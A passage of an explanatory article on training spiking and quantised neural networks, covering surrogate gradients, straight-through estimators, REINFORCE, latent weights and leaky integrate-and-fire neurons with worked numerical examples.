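# Surrogate gradients, straight-through estimators and gradient bias

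## Why backpropagation stops at a spike or a rounding step

Surrogate gradients and straight-through estimators are techniques for training neural networks that contain jumps, where a quantity switches from one fixed value to another with nothing in between. Spiking and quantised networks have such jumps by design. In a spiking neural network, which models the signalling of biological neurons, each unit either emits a pulse or stays silent. In a quantised network, the weights or the signals between units can take only a few values, which saves memory and computation. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach, 2020) cites speed-ups of up to 58 times over floating-point arithmetic for networks with binary weights and binary signals.

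Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, uses slopes to compute weight changes, but a spike or rounding step is a jump, which has no usable slope. Surrogate gradients and straight-through estimators keep the jump when the network computes its output, but use an artificial slope in its place when backpropagation runs. The resulting update generally differs from the true gradient, and the average difference is the gradient bias.

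### Backpropagation on two units

Training starts with a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired output. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. One could measure each derivative by nudging one weight and running the network again, but according to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), this takes N times as much computation as backpropagation for N weights. Backpropagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described for layered networks, computes every derivative with one forward pass and one backward pass.

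Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which states that if y depends on h, and h depends on a, then the derivative of y with respect to a is the derivative of y with respect to h times the derivative of h with respect to a. For example, a network with one hidden unit and one output unit receives the input x = 2. The hidden unit multiplies it by the weight w₁ = 0.5, which gives a = 1, and passes the result through the logistic sigmoid F(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This gives h = F(1) = 0.731. The output unit multiplies h by w₂ = 2, so the output is y = 1.462. If the desired output is 0.5, the squared-error loss is L = ½(y − 0.5)² = 0.463.

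The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies slopes on the way back to w₁:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂a · ∂a/∂w₁ = 0.962 × 2 × 0.197 × 2 ≈ 0.757

For w₂ the path is shorter, and the derivative is 0.962 × 0.731 = 0.703. Subtracting a tenth of each derivative from its weight gives w₁ = 0.424 and w₂ = 1.930, and a second forward pass gives a loss of 0.362. In a larger network a unit feeds several others, and the backward pass adds the contributions from all of them. Each path from the loss to a weight still contributes a product that includes the slope of every unit on the path.

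### One flat factor

Rumelhart and colleagues required only that the function inside a unit have a bounded derivative. A step function, which jumps between fixed values and is flat elsewhere, fails this requirement at the jump, where it has no derivative. The bigger problem is the flat parts, where the derivative is zero. Suppose the hidden unit now outputs 1 when a is above zero and 0 otherwise. This is the core of a spiking neuron, which fires when its membrane potential, a running total of its inputs, reaches a threshold. With the same weights as before, the unit fires, the output is 2 and the loss is 1.125.

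| Factor | Smooth hidden unit | Step hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| ∂L/∂y, error at the output | 0.962 | 1.5 |
| ∂y/∂h, the weight w₂ | 2 | 2 |
| ∂h/∂a, slope of the hidden unit | 0.197 | 0 |
| ∂a/∂w₁, the input x | 2 | 2 |
| Product, ∂L/∂w₁ | 0.757 | 0 |

The other three factors are nonzero, but the product is still zero. Any positive w₁ gives a loss of 1.125, while any negative w₁ turns the unit off and gives a loss of 0.125. Gradient descent can't move w₁ from positive to negative, because the derivative is zero on both sides. The output weight w₂ still has a derivative of 1.5 because it comes after the step. Adjusting w₂ alone could correct the error on a single training example, but with many examples the hidden unit has to fire for some inputs and not for others, and w₁ receives no gradient to train it to do this.

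Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, plotted how the loss of a spiking classifier with two input, two hidden and two output units changed as they moved the hidden layer's weights in a straight line from their random starting values to their trained values. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus of zero gradient between them.

Rounding produces the same staircase. A quantised network might store a weight of 3.2 in full precision but compute with the nearest whole number, 3. If the full-precision value rises to 3.3, the network still computes with 3 and the loss stays the same, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that value is zero. Here the step acts on the weight itself, so even a weight in the last layer has no gradient once the network rounds it.

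A sharp corner, unlike a step, does not stop backpropagation. The rectifier max(0, a), a common unit in deep networks, has a kink at zero, but its slope is 1 for all positive inputs. Bengio and colleagues cite the success of rectifier networks as evidence against the old belief that gradient training needs functions that are smooth everywhere. Training does still need a slope that is not zero almost everywhere.

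### The shared remedy

Researchers working on spiking networks and on quantised networks arrived at the same fix. They keep the step in the forward pass but replace its derivative with a nonzero function in the backward pass.

```
forward(a):
    remember a
    return step(a)              # the real jump

backward(a, incoming_gradient):
    return incoming_gradient * substitute(a)   # not * 0
```

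The function `substitute` is the surrogate derivative. In the spiking literature, the update direction from the backward pass is called the surrogate gradient. In the literature on quantised networks, the rule is usually called the straight-through estimator (STE), and its simplest form sets `substitute` to the constant 1.

*Higher-order derivatives*, a documentation page for JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically, gives working code for a straight-through estimator for rounding. The code adds two terms. The first, x minus a frozen copy of x, has value 0 and slope 1. The second, a frozen copy of the rounded x, has the right value and slope 0. For an input of 3.2, plain rounding and the straight-through version both return 3.0, but the gradient is 0.0 for plain rounding and 1.0 for the straight-through version.

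In the two-unit network, a substitute slope of 1 changes the gradient for w₁ from 0 to 1.5 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 6. Subtracting a tenth of that moves w₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, so the hidden unit outputs 0 and the loss drops to 0.125. Using the sigmoid's slope instead gives a gradient of 1.18, which moves w₁ in the same direction by about a fifth as much. Both gradients are useful here, but neither is the true derivative of the step network's loss, because the backward pass differentiates a different function from the one the forward pass computes. Nothing guarantees that this mismatch will always be so harmless.

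### Bias and variance

An estimator is a method for approximating, usually from random samples, a quantity that would take too much computation to find exactly. Its bias is its average result minus the true value, and its variance is the average squared distance of its results from that average.

Suppose the true derivative is 2. Estimator A returns −8 or 12 with equal probability, so its average is 2, its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Estimator B returns 2.9 or 3.1 with equal probability, so its average is 3, its bias is 1 and its variance is 0.01. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it is 100 for A and 1.01 for B. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias. Averaging about 100 draws of A therefore gives the same error as a single draw of B. As the number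 of draws grows, A's error approaches 0 and B's approaches 1.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues describe bias as a systematic error, but argue that in deep networks, accepting a small amount of it can greatly reduce variance and make the gradient estimate more reliable overall. Whether the trade is good depends on how large the bias is, and measuring it requires a true gradient for comparison. The literal derivative of a step network is unsuitable because it is zero, so every useful update would count entirely as error. The usual reference comes from a network whose units fire at random.

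### A unit that fires at random

Let the hidden unit output 1 with probability F(a) and 0 otherwise, where F is again the sigmoid. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this unit is equivalent to an ordinary threshold unit with random noise added to its input. The unit fires when a plus the noise exceeds zero, and the distribution of the noise determines the shape of F. Neuroscientists call this randomness escape noise. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, compare the random and deterministic units and note that the random unit becomes the deterministic one as F gets steeper.

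Write L₁ for the loss when the unit fires and L₀ for the loss when it does not. The expected loss, the average over many runs with the same weights, is

E[L] = F(a)·L₁ + (1 − F(a))·L₀

In the two-unit network L₁ = 1.125 and L₀ = 0.125, so the expected loss is 0.125 + F(a), a smooth curve in a. At a = 1 it equals 0.856. No single run ever produces that value: each run gives 1.125 or 0.125, and each taken alone is as flat in a as before. The average has a slope because a small rise in a makes the worse outcome slightly more frequent. Differentiating gives

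∂E[L]/∂a = F′(a)·(L₁ − L₀)

which is 0.197 × 1 = 0.197 here. The same construction works for a stochastic binary network, in which every hidden unit fires at random. Shekhovtsov and colleagues show that its expected loss is differentiable in all the weights whenever F is smooth.

Computing that gradient exactly means averaging over 2ⁿᴸ firing patterns in a network with n units in each of L layers. Shekhovtsov and colleagues greatly reduce the computation by arranging the sum layer by layer, but each layer then needs a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix, which has about 10³⁰ rows at 100 units. The difficulty comes from the difference L₁ − L₀, which compares the run that happened with one that did not. Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, note that a direct comparison takes two forward passes for every neuron.

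### REINFORCE, the unbiased alternative

One estimator gets by with a single run and no bias at all. Williams named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In general it multiplies the loss by the derivative of the log-probability of what the unit did. For a unit with a sigmoid firing probability this comes to

ĝ = (h − F(a))·(L − b)

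where h is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if not, and b is a baseline, any number that does not depend on h. If the unit fired and the loss came out high, ĝ is positive and gradient descent makes firing less likely. In the two-unit network with b = 0, the estimate is 0.303 when the unit fires and −0.091 when it does not; weighted by their probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, these average to exactly 0.197. The formula uses only the value of the loss, never its slope, so jumps elsewhere in the network do it no harm.

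The drawback of REINFORCE is its variance, which comes from the other units. For a unit on its own, the best baseline by the formula of Bengio and colleagues is 0.394, and with it both outcomes give an estimate of 0.197, so the variance is zero. If K units each fire with probability ½ and the loss is the number that fire, the true derivative for each unit is 0.25. But REINFORCE multiplies each unit's deviation by the whole loss, including the contributions of the K − 1 units it doesn't influence. Even with the mean loss as baseline, the variance of each unit's estimate is (K − 1)/16. The standard deviation is therefore 2.5 for 101 units and 25 for 10,001 units, the latter a hundred times the derivative.

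Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, derived this linear growth in variance for losses that are sums of independent or weakly related terms. Without a baseline, the variance grows with the square of the number of terms, according to the review *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). The variance stays bounded for gradients that pass backward through continuous random variables, because a term that does not depend on a variable contributes a slope of zero.

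REINFORCE is still used because baselines reduce its variance. When a language model is trained on several sampled answers to the same prompt, the baseline for each answer can be computed from the others. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as close to the best trade-off between simplicity and low variance for an unbiased estimate, but accepts some bias to reduce the variance further. *PACER* (2026), a method for inferring causal graphs, also uses REINFORCE because it is unbiased, though its variance in large graph spaces is still not fully understood.

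Deep networks of binary units are a harder case. Shekhovtsov and colleagues tested variance-reduced versions of REINFORCE on them and found the variance still too high for practical use. More elaborate unbiased estimators reduce it further, but they need more passes as the number of layers grows, and as of 2020 nobody had applied them to stochastic binary networks of more than two layers.

Bengio and colleagues had already compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, using a network in which 2,000 random binary units switched parts of the computation on and off. The unbiased estimator gave a test error of 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switching part of the network than for the rest. The straight-through estimator, which they called "clearly a biased estimator", gave a test error of 1.39%.

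## Straight-through estimators in quantised networks

The idea behind the straight-through estimator is older than its name. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace it to the perceptron, a single layer of threshold units that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. A perceptron unit outputs h = 1 when its weighted input a is above zero and h = 0 otherwise. If the desired output is t, the learning rule is

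w ← w − ε(h − t)x

where x is the input and ε is the learning rate, the small multiple that scales each update. The chain rule for the squared error ½(h − t)² gives (h − t) · ∂h/∂a · x. Replacing the slope ∂h/∂a with 1 turns this into the perceptron rule. The convergence proofs for the perceptron do not carry over to networks with two trainable layers, as Yin and colleagues point out.

In 2011, Krizhevsky and Hinton used the same trick inside a deep network. In *Using Very Deep Autoencoders for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, they trained a network to compress small colour images into codes of 28 or 256 bits and reconstruct the images from them. They rounded the outputs of the sigmoid code units to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and ignored the rounding in the backward pass. This worked as well as an older method that added noise to the code units, and it was simpler. Hinton's 2012 online course,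 *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, covered a random version. According to the course slides (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues), Krizhevsky had found it easier to let the code units fire at random during training.

Bengio took up the idea in a short paper of May 2013, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013), which has the estimator but no name for it. The name "straight-through" came three months later, in the paper by Bengio and colleagues that compared it with REINFORCE. For a unit that fires with probability F(a), where F is the sigmoid, their equation 13 estimates the gradient with respect to a as

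ĝ = ∂L/∂h

so the gradient at the unit's output passes unchanged to its input. They also tried a variant that multiplies by the sigmoid's slope:

ĝ = ∂L/∂h · F(a)(1 − F(a))

The version without the slope gave better results, perhaps partly because its updates were larger. The experiment pushed each switching unit to be active about 10% of the time. At F(a) = 0.1 the slope is 0.09, so leaving it out makes the update about eleven times larger at the same learning rate.

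Bengio and colleagues noted that equation 13 is biased but has the right sign for a single layer of units, and that the sign is not guaranteed with more hidden layers. Even for one layer, this claim needs a condition on the loss. In the two-unit network of the previous section, ∂L/∂h is 3 when the hidden unit fires and −1 when it does not. Firing raises the loss by 1, so the correct sign is positive. At a firing probability of 0.731, the estimate averages 1.92, which has the right sign. At a firing probability of 0.1, it averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so gradient descent would make the unit fire more often. The sign is guaranteed to be right when the loss is linear in h, but here the loss is quadratic.

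### Which rule Hinton proposed

Bengio and colleagues credited the estimator to Hinton's lecture and described it as treating the threshold "as if it had been the identity function". Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, checked the recording and found a different rule. Hinton's rule is to pick a binary value at random on the forward pass, then run backpropagation as if the unit had output its firing probability F(a), whose derivative with respect to a is the sigmoid's slope. Equation 13 is therefore Bengio and colleagues' own rule, and Hinton's is the variant they found to work less well.

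The confusion arises easily because the step that is given a slope of 1 can start in two places. A random unit can compare the sigmoid output F(a) with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If only this comparison is given a slope of 1, the sigmoid's slope stays in the chain rule. It disappears if the whole step from a to h is given a slope of 1, as in equation 13. Krizhevsky and Hinton rounded after the sigmoid, so their 2011 rule also kept its slope, which supports Shekhovtsov and Yanush's reading.

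Later papers often reverse these attributions. Yin and colleagues attribute the identity version to Hinton and the sigmoid version to Bengio and colleagues. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), which deals with variables that have several possible values, also credits Bengio and colleagues with a formula that includes the slope of the probabilities. The lecture number is also doubtful, because Bengio and colleagues cite lecture 15b, but the binary codes are in 15d in the slides by Hinton and colleagues.

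"Identity STE" is a clearer name for equation 13, and "noise-matched STE" is clearer for Hinton's rule, because the slope in Hinton's rule comes from the noise that makes the unit fire at random. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses "straight-through estimator" in a broad sense that allows any surrogate derivative.

### Surrogate derivatives for the sign function

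Binary networks usually code their two values as −1 and +1, and the step is the sign function. Four surrogates for its derivative are common.

| Surrogate derivative | Formula | At a = 0.4 | At a = 1.5 | Matching noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Clipped identity | 1 if −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | uniform on [−1, 1] |
| Tanh | 1 − tanh²(a) | 0.856 | 0.181 | logistic |
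| Piecewise quadratic | max(0, 1 − abs(a)/2) | 0.8 | 0.25 | triangular on [−2, 2] |

The last row gives the slope of the curve a − a|a|/4 between −2 and 2, and is named after the two pieces of parabola that make up that curve. The original version, ApproxSign, is half as wide and twice as steep, with slope 2 − 2|a| between −1 and 1. The table follows Shekhovtsov and Yanush in scaling each curve to have slope 1 at zero.

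The noise that matches a surrogate gradient can be found from the unit's average output. A unit that outputs +1 with probability F(a) and −1 otherwise has average output 2F(a) − 1, with slope 2F′(a). The factor 2 is the height of the jump from −1 to +1. For uniform noise between −1 and 1, F(a) = (a + 1)/2 in that range, so the average output is a, clipped at −1 and +1. Its slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, which is the gradient used by the clipped identity estimator. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) uses this argument to explain why the clipped identity works.

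The clipped identity became the standard choice after *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), by Hubara, Courbariaux and others, used it to train networks with binary weights and activations. It sets the gradient to zero for units far from the threshold, where a small change in the input can't flip the output. The forward pass in these networks usually takes the plain sign of a, without the noise that would justify the slope. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still applies the rule to hidden units, and *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) applies it to weights, with a polynomial-based rule for the units.

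When the forward-pass noise matches the backward-pass slope, the shape of the noise distribution seems to matter little. Shekhovtsov and Yanush trained a network with binary weights and binary units on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once for each of the three noise distributions in the table. With the noise switched off, test accuracy was 89.6% for logistic noise, 89.7% for uniform and 89.5% for triangular.

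The clipped identity gives different slopes for sign(a) and sign(10a), even though the two functions are identical. The slope is 1 up to |a| = 1 for the first and 10 up to |a| = 0.1 for the second. Noise-matched slopes avoid this because rescaling the input also rescales the noise. Even a missing factor of 2 can harm training, as Shekhovtsov and Yanush showed with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data through a compressed code. Its loss has a reconstruction term, whose gradient needs an estimator, and a term that keeps the code close to a fixed distribution, whose gradient is exact. Leaving out the 2, as an earlier paper had done, halves only the reconstruction gradient, so the other term has too much weight. Training was substantially worse at all three learning rates they tried.

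### One latent weight in a 2-bit quantiser

Gradient descent would fail if it updated quantised weights directly, because each update is far too small to move a weight from one allowed value to the next. *BinaryConnect* (2015), which trained networks with binary weights, therefore kept a real-valued copy of each weight, known as the latent weight. It used the binary value in the forward and backward passes and applied each update to the latent weight, where small changes could accumulate.

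A 2-bit quantiser has four levels, for example −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, with boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Suppose the latent weight is 0.463, the input is 2, the desired output is 1.3 and the learning rate is 0.01. The forward pass rounds the weight to 0.25, so the output is 0.5 and the squared-error loss is ½(0.5 − 1.3)² = 0.32. The derivative with respect to the rounded weight is (0.5 − 1.3) × 2 = −1.6. The identity STE uses this derivative as the gradient for the latent weight, which becomes 0.463 + 0.016 = 0.479. The updated weight still rounds to 0.25, so the loss has not changed, but two more updates carry the latent weight across the boundary at 0.5.

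| Update | Latent weight | Rounded weight | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| 7 | 0.515 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The quantised weight never settles, because the ideal value, 0.65, is not an allowed level. The gradient is negative at 0.25 and positive at 0.75, so the latent weight keeps crossing the boundary between them. From update 6 on, the quantised weight repeats a cycle of one step at 0.25 and four at 0.75. Its average over the cycle is exactly 0.65, but the finished network has to use one level or the other. *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) describes how the latent weights are discarded after training and only the quantised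 ones are kept.

Binary networks usually clip latent weights to the range from −1 to 1. According to *Quantized Neural Networks*, the latent weights would otherwise grow very large without affecting the binary weights.

### Rounding a weight and rounding an activation

The same code can round weights and activations (the output signals of units), but the surrogate derivative has a different role in each case, and results about one often don't hold for the other.

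If a network rounds only its weights and is otherwise smooth, backpropagation computes the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each rounded weight. The surrogate derivative is used only in the last step, from the rounded weight to its latent copy, so it scales only that weight's update, much like a separate learning rate. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) uses this observation to bound the gap between training with a custom surrogate derivative for the weights and training with the identity STE at a rescaled learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, each step widens the gap by at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the difference between the two runs' gradients and one proportional to the square of the learning rate.

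If a network rounds its activations, the gradient for every earlier layer passes through the surrogate derivative. The gradient for a weight in the first of ten such layers contains ten surrogate factors, so if each is off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the gradient is off by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Activations also have no latent copy, since the network recomputes them for each input. Yin and colleagues describe weight rounding as a constraint on the allowed weights, and activation rounding as a problem of gradients that are zero almost everywhere. For a small network with binary activations, they proved that the identity STE can fail near certain minima where the derivatives of a rectifier and a clipped rectifier succeed.

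### The claim that latent weights do not exist

In *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) replaced the binary weights in trained binary networks with the latent weights. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, even after they recomputed the networks' normalisation statistics. On the usual account, the latent weights are the real weights and the binary ones approximate them, so accuracy should have risen.

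Helwegen and colleagues propose splitting a latent weight into its sign, which is the binary weight, and its magnitude. The magnitude has no effect on the network's output and only determines how much gradient must build up before the sign flips, so they call it inertia and regard it as part of the optimiser. They prove that scaling the learning rate and the initial latent weights by the same factor never changes the sequence of binary weights, provided that the surrogate derivative doesn't depend on the magnitude. For example, if the gradient is always 1, a latent weight that starts at 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.01 flips sign at the sixth update, and so does one that starts at 5 with a learning rate of 1. Clipping usually breaks the theorem's conditions, but the effect still appeared in practice. With a standard initialisation, a learning rate of 1 did much better than 0.01, and dividing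 the initial weights by 100 produced the same improvement at a rate of 0.01.

If latent weights are only a memory of past gradients, a simpler memory should do. Their optimiser, Bop, keeps a moving average m of the gradient for each binary weight w:

m ← (1 − γ)m + γ · ∂L/∂w

The Bop optimiser flips a binary weight w when m, a moving average of its gradient, has the same sign as w and |m| reaches a threshold τ. The matching sign means that the loss would fall if w moved towards its other value. On CIFAR-10, Bop reached 91.3% test accuracy, against 90.9% for a carefully tuned baseline with latent weights. With τ = 0, even a weak signal could flip a weight, and validation accuracy became erratic and declined over time.

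Bop still stores one real number per weight, m, which is an average in which old gradients fade. A latent weight that starts at zero is instead the negative of the learning rate times the sum of all past gradients. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the approximation view than against the need for some real-valued memory. There is also a case for using latent weights more fully. *Improving Binary Neural Networks through Fully Utilizing Latent Weights* (2021) adds them to the network's computation during training, so that they help to extract features.

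### Latent weights as probabilities

Shekhovtsov and Yanush answered with a section called "Latent Weights do Exist!". They start from a network with random weights. Each weight w is +1 with probability θ = F(η) and −1 otherwise, where η is the latent weight. The expected loss is a smooth function of θ, so gradient descent can be applied to θ, but θ has to stay between 0 and 1.

The simplest way to keep it there is projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves any value outside the range back to the nearest end:

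θ ← clip(θ − εg, 0, 1)

where g is the derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ. With noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, θ = (η + 1)/2, and the same update in terms of η becomes

η ← clip(η − 4ε · ∂E[L]/∂η, −1, 1)

This is the procedure in *Binarized Neural Networks* when rounding is random. Clipping the latent weights is equivalent to keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1.

Mirror descent handles the limits differently. It picks the new θ that minimises

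gθ + (1/ε) · D(θ, θₒ)

where θₒ is the current probability and D measures how far the new one is from it. For D they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which penalises changes near 0 and 1 more heavily. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = log(θₒ/(1 − θₒ)) − εg

If F is the sigmoid, log(θ/(1 − θ)) equals η, so the update is η ← η − εg. With θₒ = 0.9, g = −1 and ε = 0.5, an ordinary step gives 1.4, which projection cuts back to 1. Mirror descent raises η from 2.197 to 2.697, and the probability becomes 0.937.

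Because g is a derivative with respect to θ, ordinary gradient descent on η would multiply it by the slope F′(η), which the identity STE leaves out. This omission adds an error for hidden units, but for weights it turns gradient descent on η into mirror descent on θ, which is a sound method in its own right. Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove the mirror descent result for any strictly increasing F, with a distance D that depends on F. They also show that adding weight decay, which shrinks every latent weight slightly at each step, amounts to approximate Bayesian inference over the binary weights. The only remaining approximation is in g, which they estimate by treating the loss as linear between the weight's two values.

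Their CIFAR-10 network used this rule for its weights and noise-matched slopes for its units. It reached 89.5% to 89.7% accuracy, close to the 89.85% that *Binarized Neural Networks* reported with random rounding and above the 88.60% it reported for its deterministic version.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they study different networks. With random weights, the magnitude of η affects the forward pass. For example, η = 0.1 gives +1 with probability 0.525, and η = 3 gives +1 with probability 0.953. With deterministic rounding, both values always give +1, and the magnitude acts only as inertia, as Helwegen and colleagues argue. Most binary networks round deterministically, and the mirror-descent derivation doesn't extend to them directly. An earlier attempt to extend it made F steeper until it became a step, but according to Shekhovtsov and Yanush, mirror descent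 is no longer valid in that limit. *AdaSTE* (2021) is instead derived from the problem of minimising the loss over binary weights. It resembles BinaryConnect, but under certain conditions it replaces the sign function with a straight line whose slope depends on the data.

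## Surrogate gradients in spiking networks

A spiking neuron's membrane potential depends on earlier inputs and spikes, whereas a unit in a quantised network computes its output from the current input alone. The surrogate derivative therefore enters the chain rule once for every neuron at every time step, and its errors can build up over time as well as across layers.

### One neuron over five time steps

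Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Incoming spikes add to a current, the current charges the membrane potential, and both leak away unless more spikes arrive. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential drops. In the discrete-time form given by Neftci and colleagues, with the threshold at 1, a neuron with a single input follows these equations:

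I[n+1] = αI[n] + wX[n]

U[n+1] = βU[n] + I[n] − S[n]

S[n] = 1 if U[n] ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Here X[n] is 1 if an input spike arrives at step n, w is the weight, I is the current, U is the membrane potential and S is the output spike. The constants α and β are the fractions, between 0 and 1, of the current and the potential that remain after one step. With several inputs, wX[n] becomes a sum, and recurrent connections add more terms of the same kind.

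The term −S[n] is a soft reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential. *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) also describes the hard reset, which sets the potential to a fixed value, often 0.

The table follows one neuron with α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and w = 0.5.

| Step n | Input X | Current I | Potential U | Output S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
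| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.295 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.924 | 0 |

At step 3 the potential is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.15, so the neuron fires. Without the reset, the potential at step 4 would be 1.295 instead of 0.295. At step 5 the potential rises to 0.924, just below the threshold.

### Backpropagation through time

Suppose the neuron should have fired at step 5, and the loss is ½(S[5] − 1)² = 0.5. A small change in w leaves the loss at 0.5, so the true derivative is zero. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) treats the five steps as five layers of a deep network that share the same weight, and runs the chain rule from the last step to the first. Let h[n] be the surrogate derivative that replaces the slope of S[n] with respect to U[n]. The backward pass then computes

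∂L/∂U[n] = ∂L/∂S[n] · h[n] + ∂L/∂U[n+1] · (β − h[n])

where ∂L/∂S[n] covers the effect of the spike on the loss and on other neurons. The second term covers the neuron's own next potential. The factor β comes from the leak, and −h[n] comes from the reset, because a spike at step n lowers the next potential by 1.

Many implementations treat the reset as a constant in the backward pass, which removes the −h[n] term. The next table was computed this way, with the surrogate h = 1/(1 + 10|U − 1|)². The derivative for the current is ∂L/∂I[n] = ∂L/∂U[n+1] + α · ∂L/∂I[n+1], and an input spike at step n adds ∂L/∂I[n+1] to the weight gradient.

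| Step n | h[n] | ∂L/∂U[n] | ∂L/∂I[n] | Contribution to ∂L/∂w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.321 | −0.321 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.015 | −0.257 | −0.321 | −0.321 |
| 3 | 0.160 | −0.205 | −0.417 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.028 | −0.164 | −0.414 | −0.414 |
| 1 | 0.008 | −0.131 | −0.371 | −0.371 |

The contributions add up to about −1.11. Subtracting a tenth of that raises w from 0.5 to 0.611, and in the next forward pass the neuron fires at steps 3 and 5, which brings the loss to zero.

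Keeping the reset path changes the gradient to about −1.00. The difference grows with the height of the surrogate. If h were ten times as tall, the factor β − h at step 3 would be 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and the computed effect of w on U[5] would fall from 3.45 to 0.81. The correct value is 3.45. When w rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the neuron still fires at step 3 and the reset is still exactly 1, so U[5] rises from 0.924 to 0.958, or 3.45 per unit of w. Cutting the reset path therefore gives the exact derivative of this potential as long as the earlier spike stays at the same step. Neftci and colleagues report that training works better without the reset term, and Huang and colleagues cut it for stability.

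BPTT stores the state of every neuron at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. The alternative is to carry derivatives forward in time alongside the simulation. According to Neftci and colleagues, this takes memory proportional to the cube of the number of neurons in a layer without further approximations. SuperSpike, a forward learning rule, combines a surrogate derivative with quantities available at each connection, which makes it more plausible as a model of the brain.

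### Three common surrogates

The fast sigmoid and arctangent formulas below follow the code and default settings of snnTorch, a Python library for spiking networks. In each formula, x is the distance of the membrane potential from the threshold.

| Surrogate | Formula | At a distance of 0.1 | At a distance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid, k = 25 | 1/(1 + k·abs(x))² | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| Arctangent, c = 2 | (c/2)/(1 + (πcx/2)²) | 0.910 | 0.288 |
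| Triangular, k = 1 | max(0, 1 − k·abs(x)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All three peak at 1 at these settings, but their widths differ greatly. The fast sigmoid is the slope of x/(1 + k|x|), an S-shaped curve that can be computed without an exponential. The first two surrogates never reach zero, but the triangular one is zero for any neuron more than 1/k from its threshold, so that neuron receives no gradient. Suitably scaled, each surrogate is also the slope of a firing probability under some form of escape noise.

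Libraries do not always compute what a surrogate's name suggests. The snnTorch documentation gives the arctangent surrogate a peak of 1/π, about 0.32, but the code gives it a peak of 1 at the default setting. With a threshold of 1, the library's "triangular" function returns 1 everywhere below the threshold and −1 everywhere above it, which is a step rather than a triangle.

### Tolerance to shape but not to scale

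*mlx-snn* (2026), which presents a spiking-network library for Apple computers, cites Zenke and Vogels (2021) for the finding that training is robust to the choice of surrogate. Zenke and Vogels trained the same network on the same data from the same initial weights, and varied the surrogate and the learning rate.

The main task was an artificial classification problem with ten classes and 1,000 examples per class. Each of 20 input neurons fired exactly once within about 50 milliseconds, so spike counts were useless and only the pattern of spike times identified the class. A network without a hidden layer could not solve the task.

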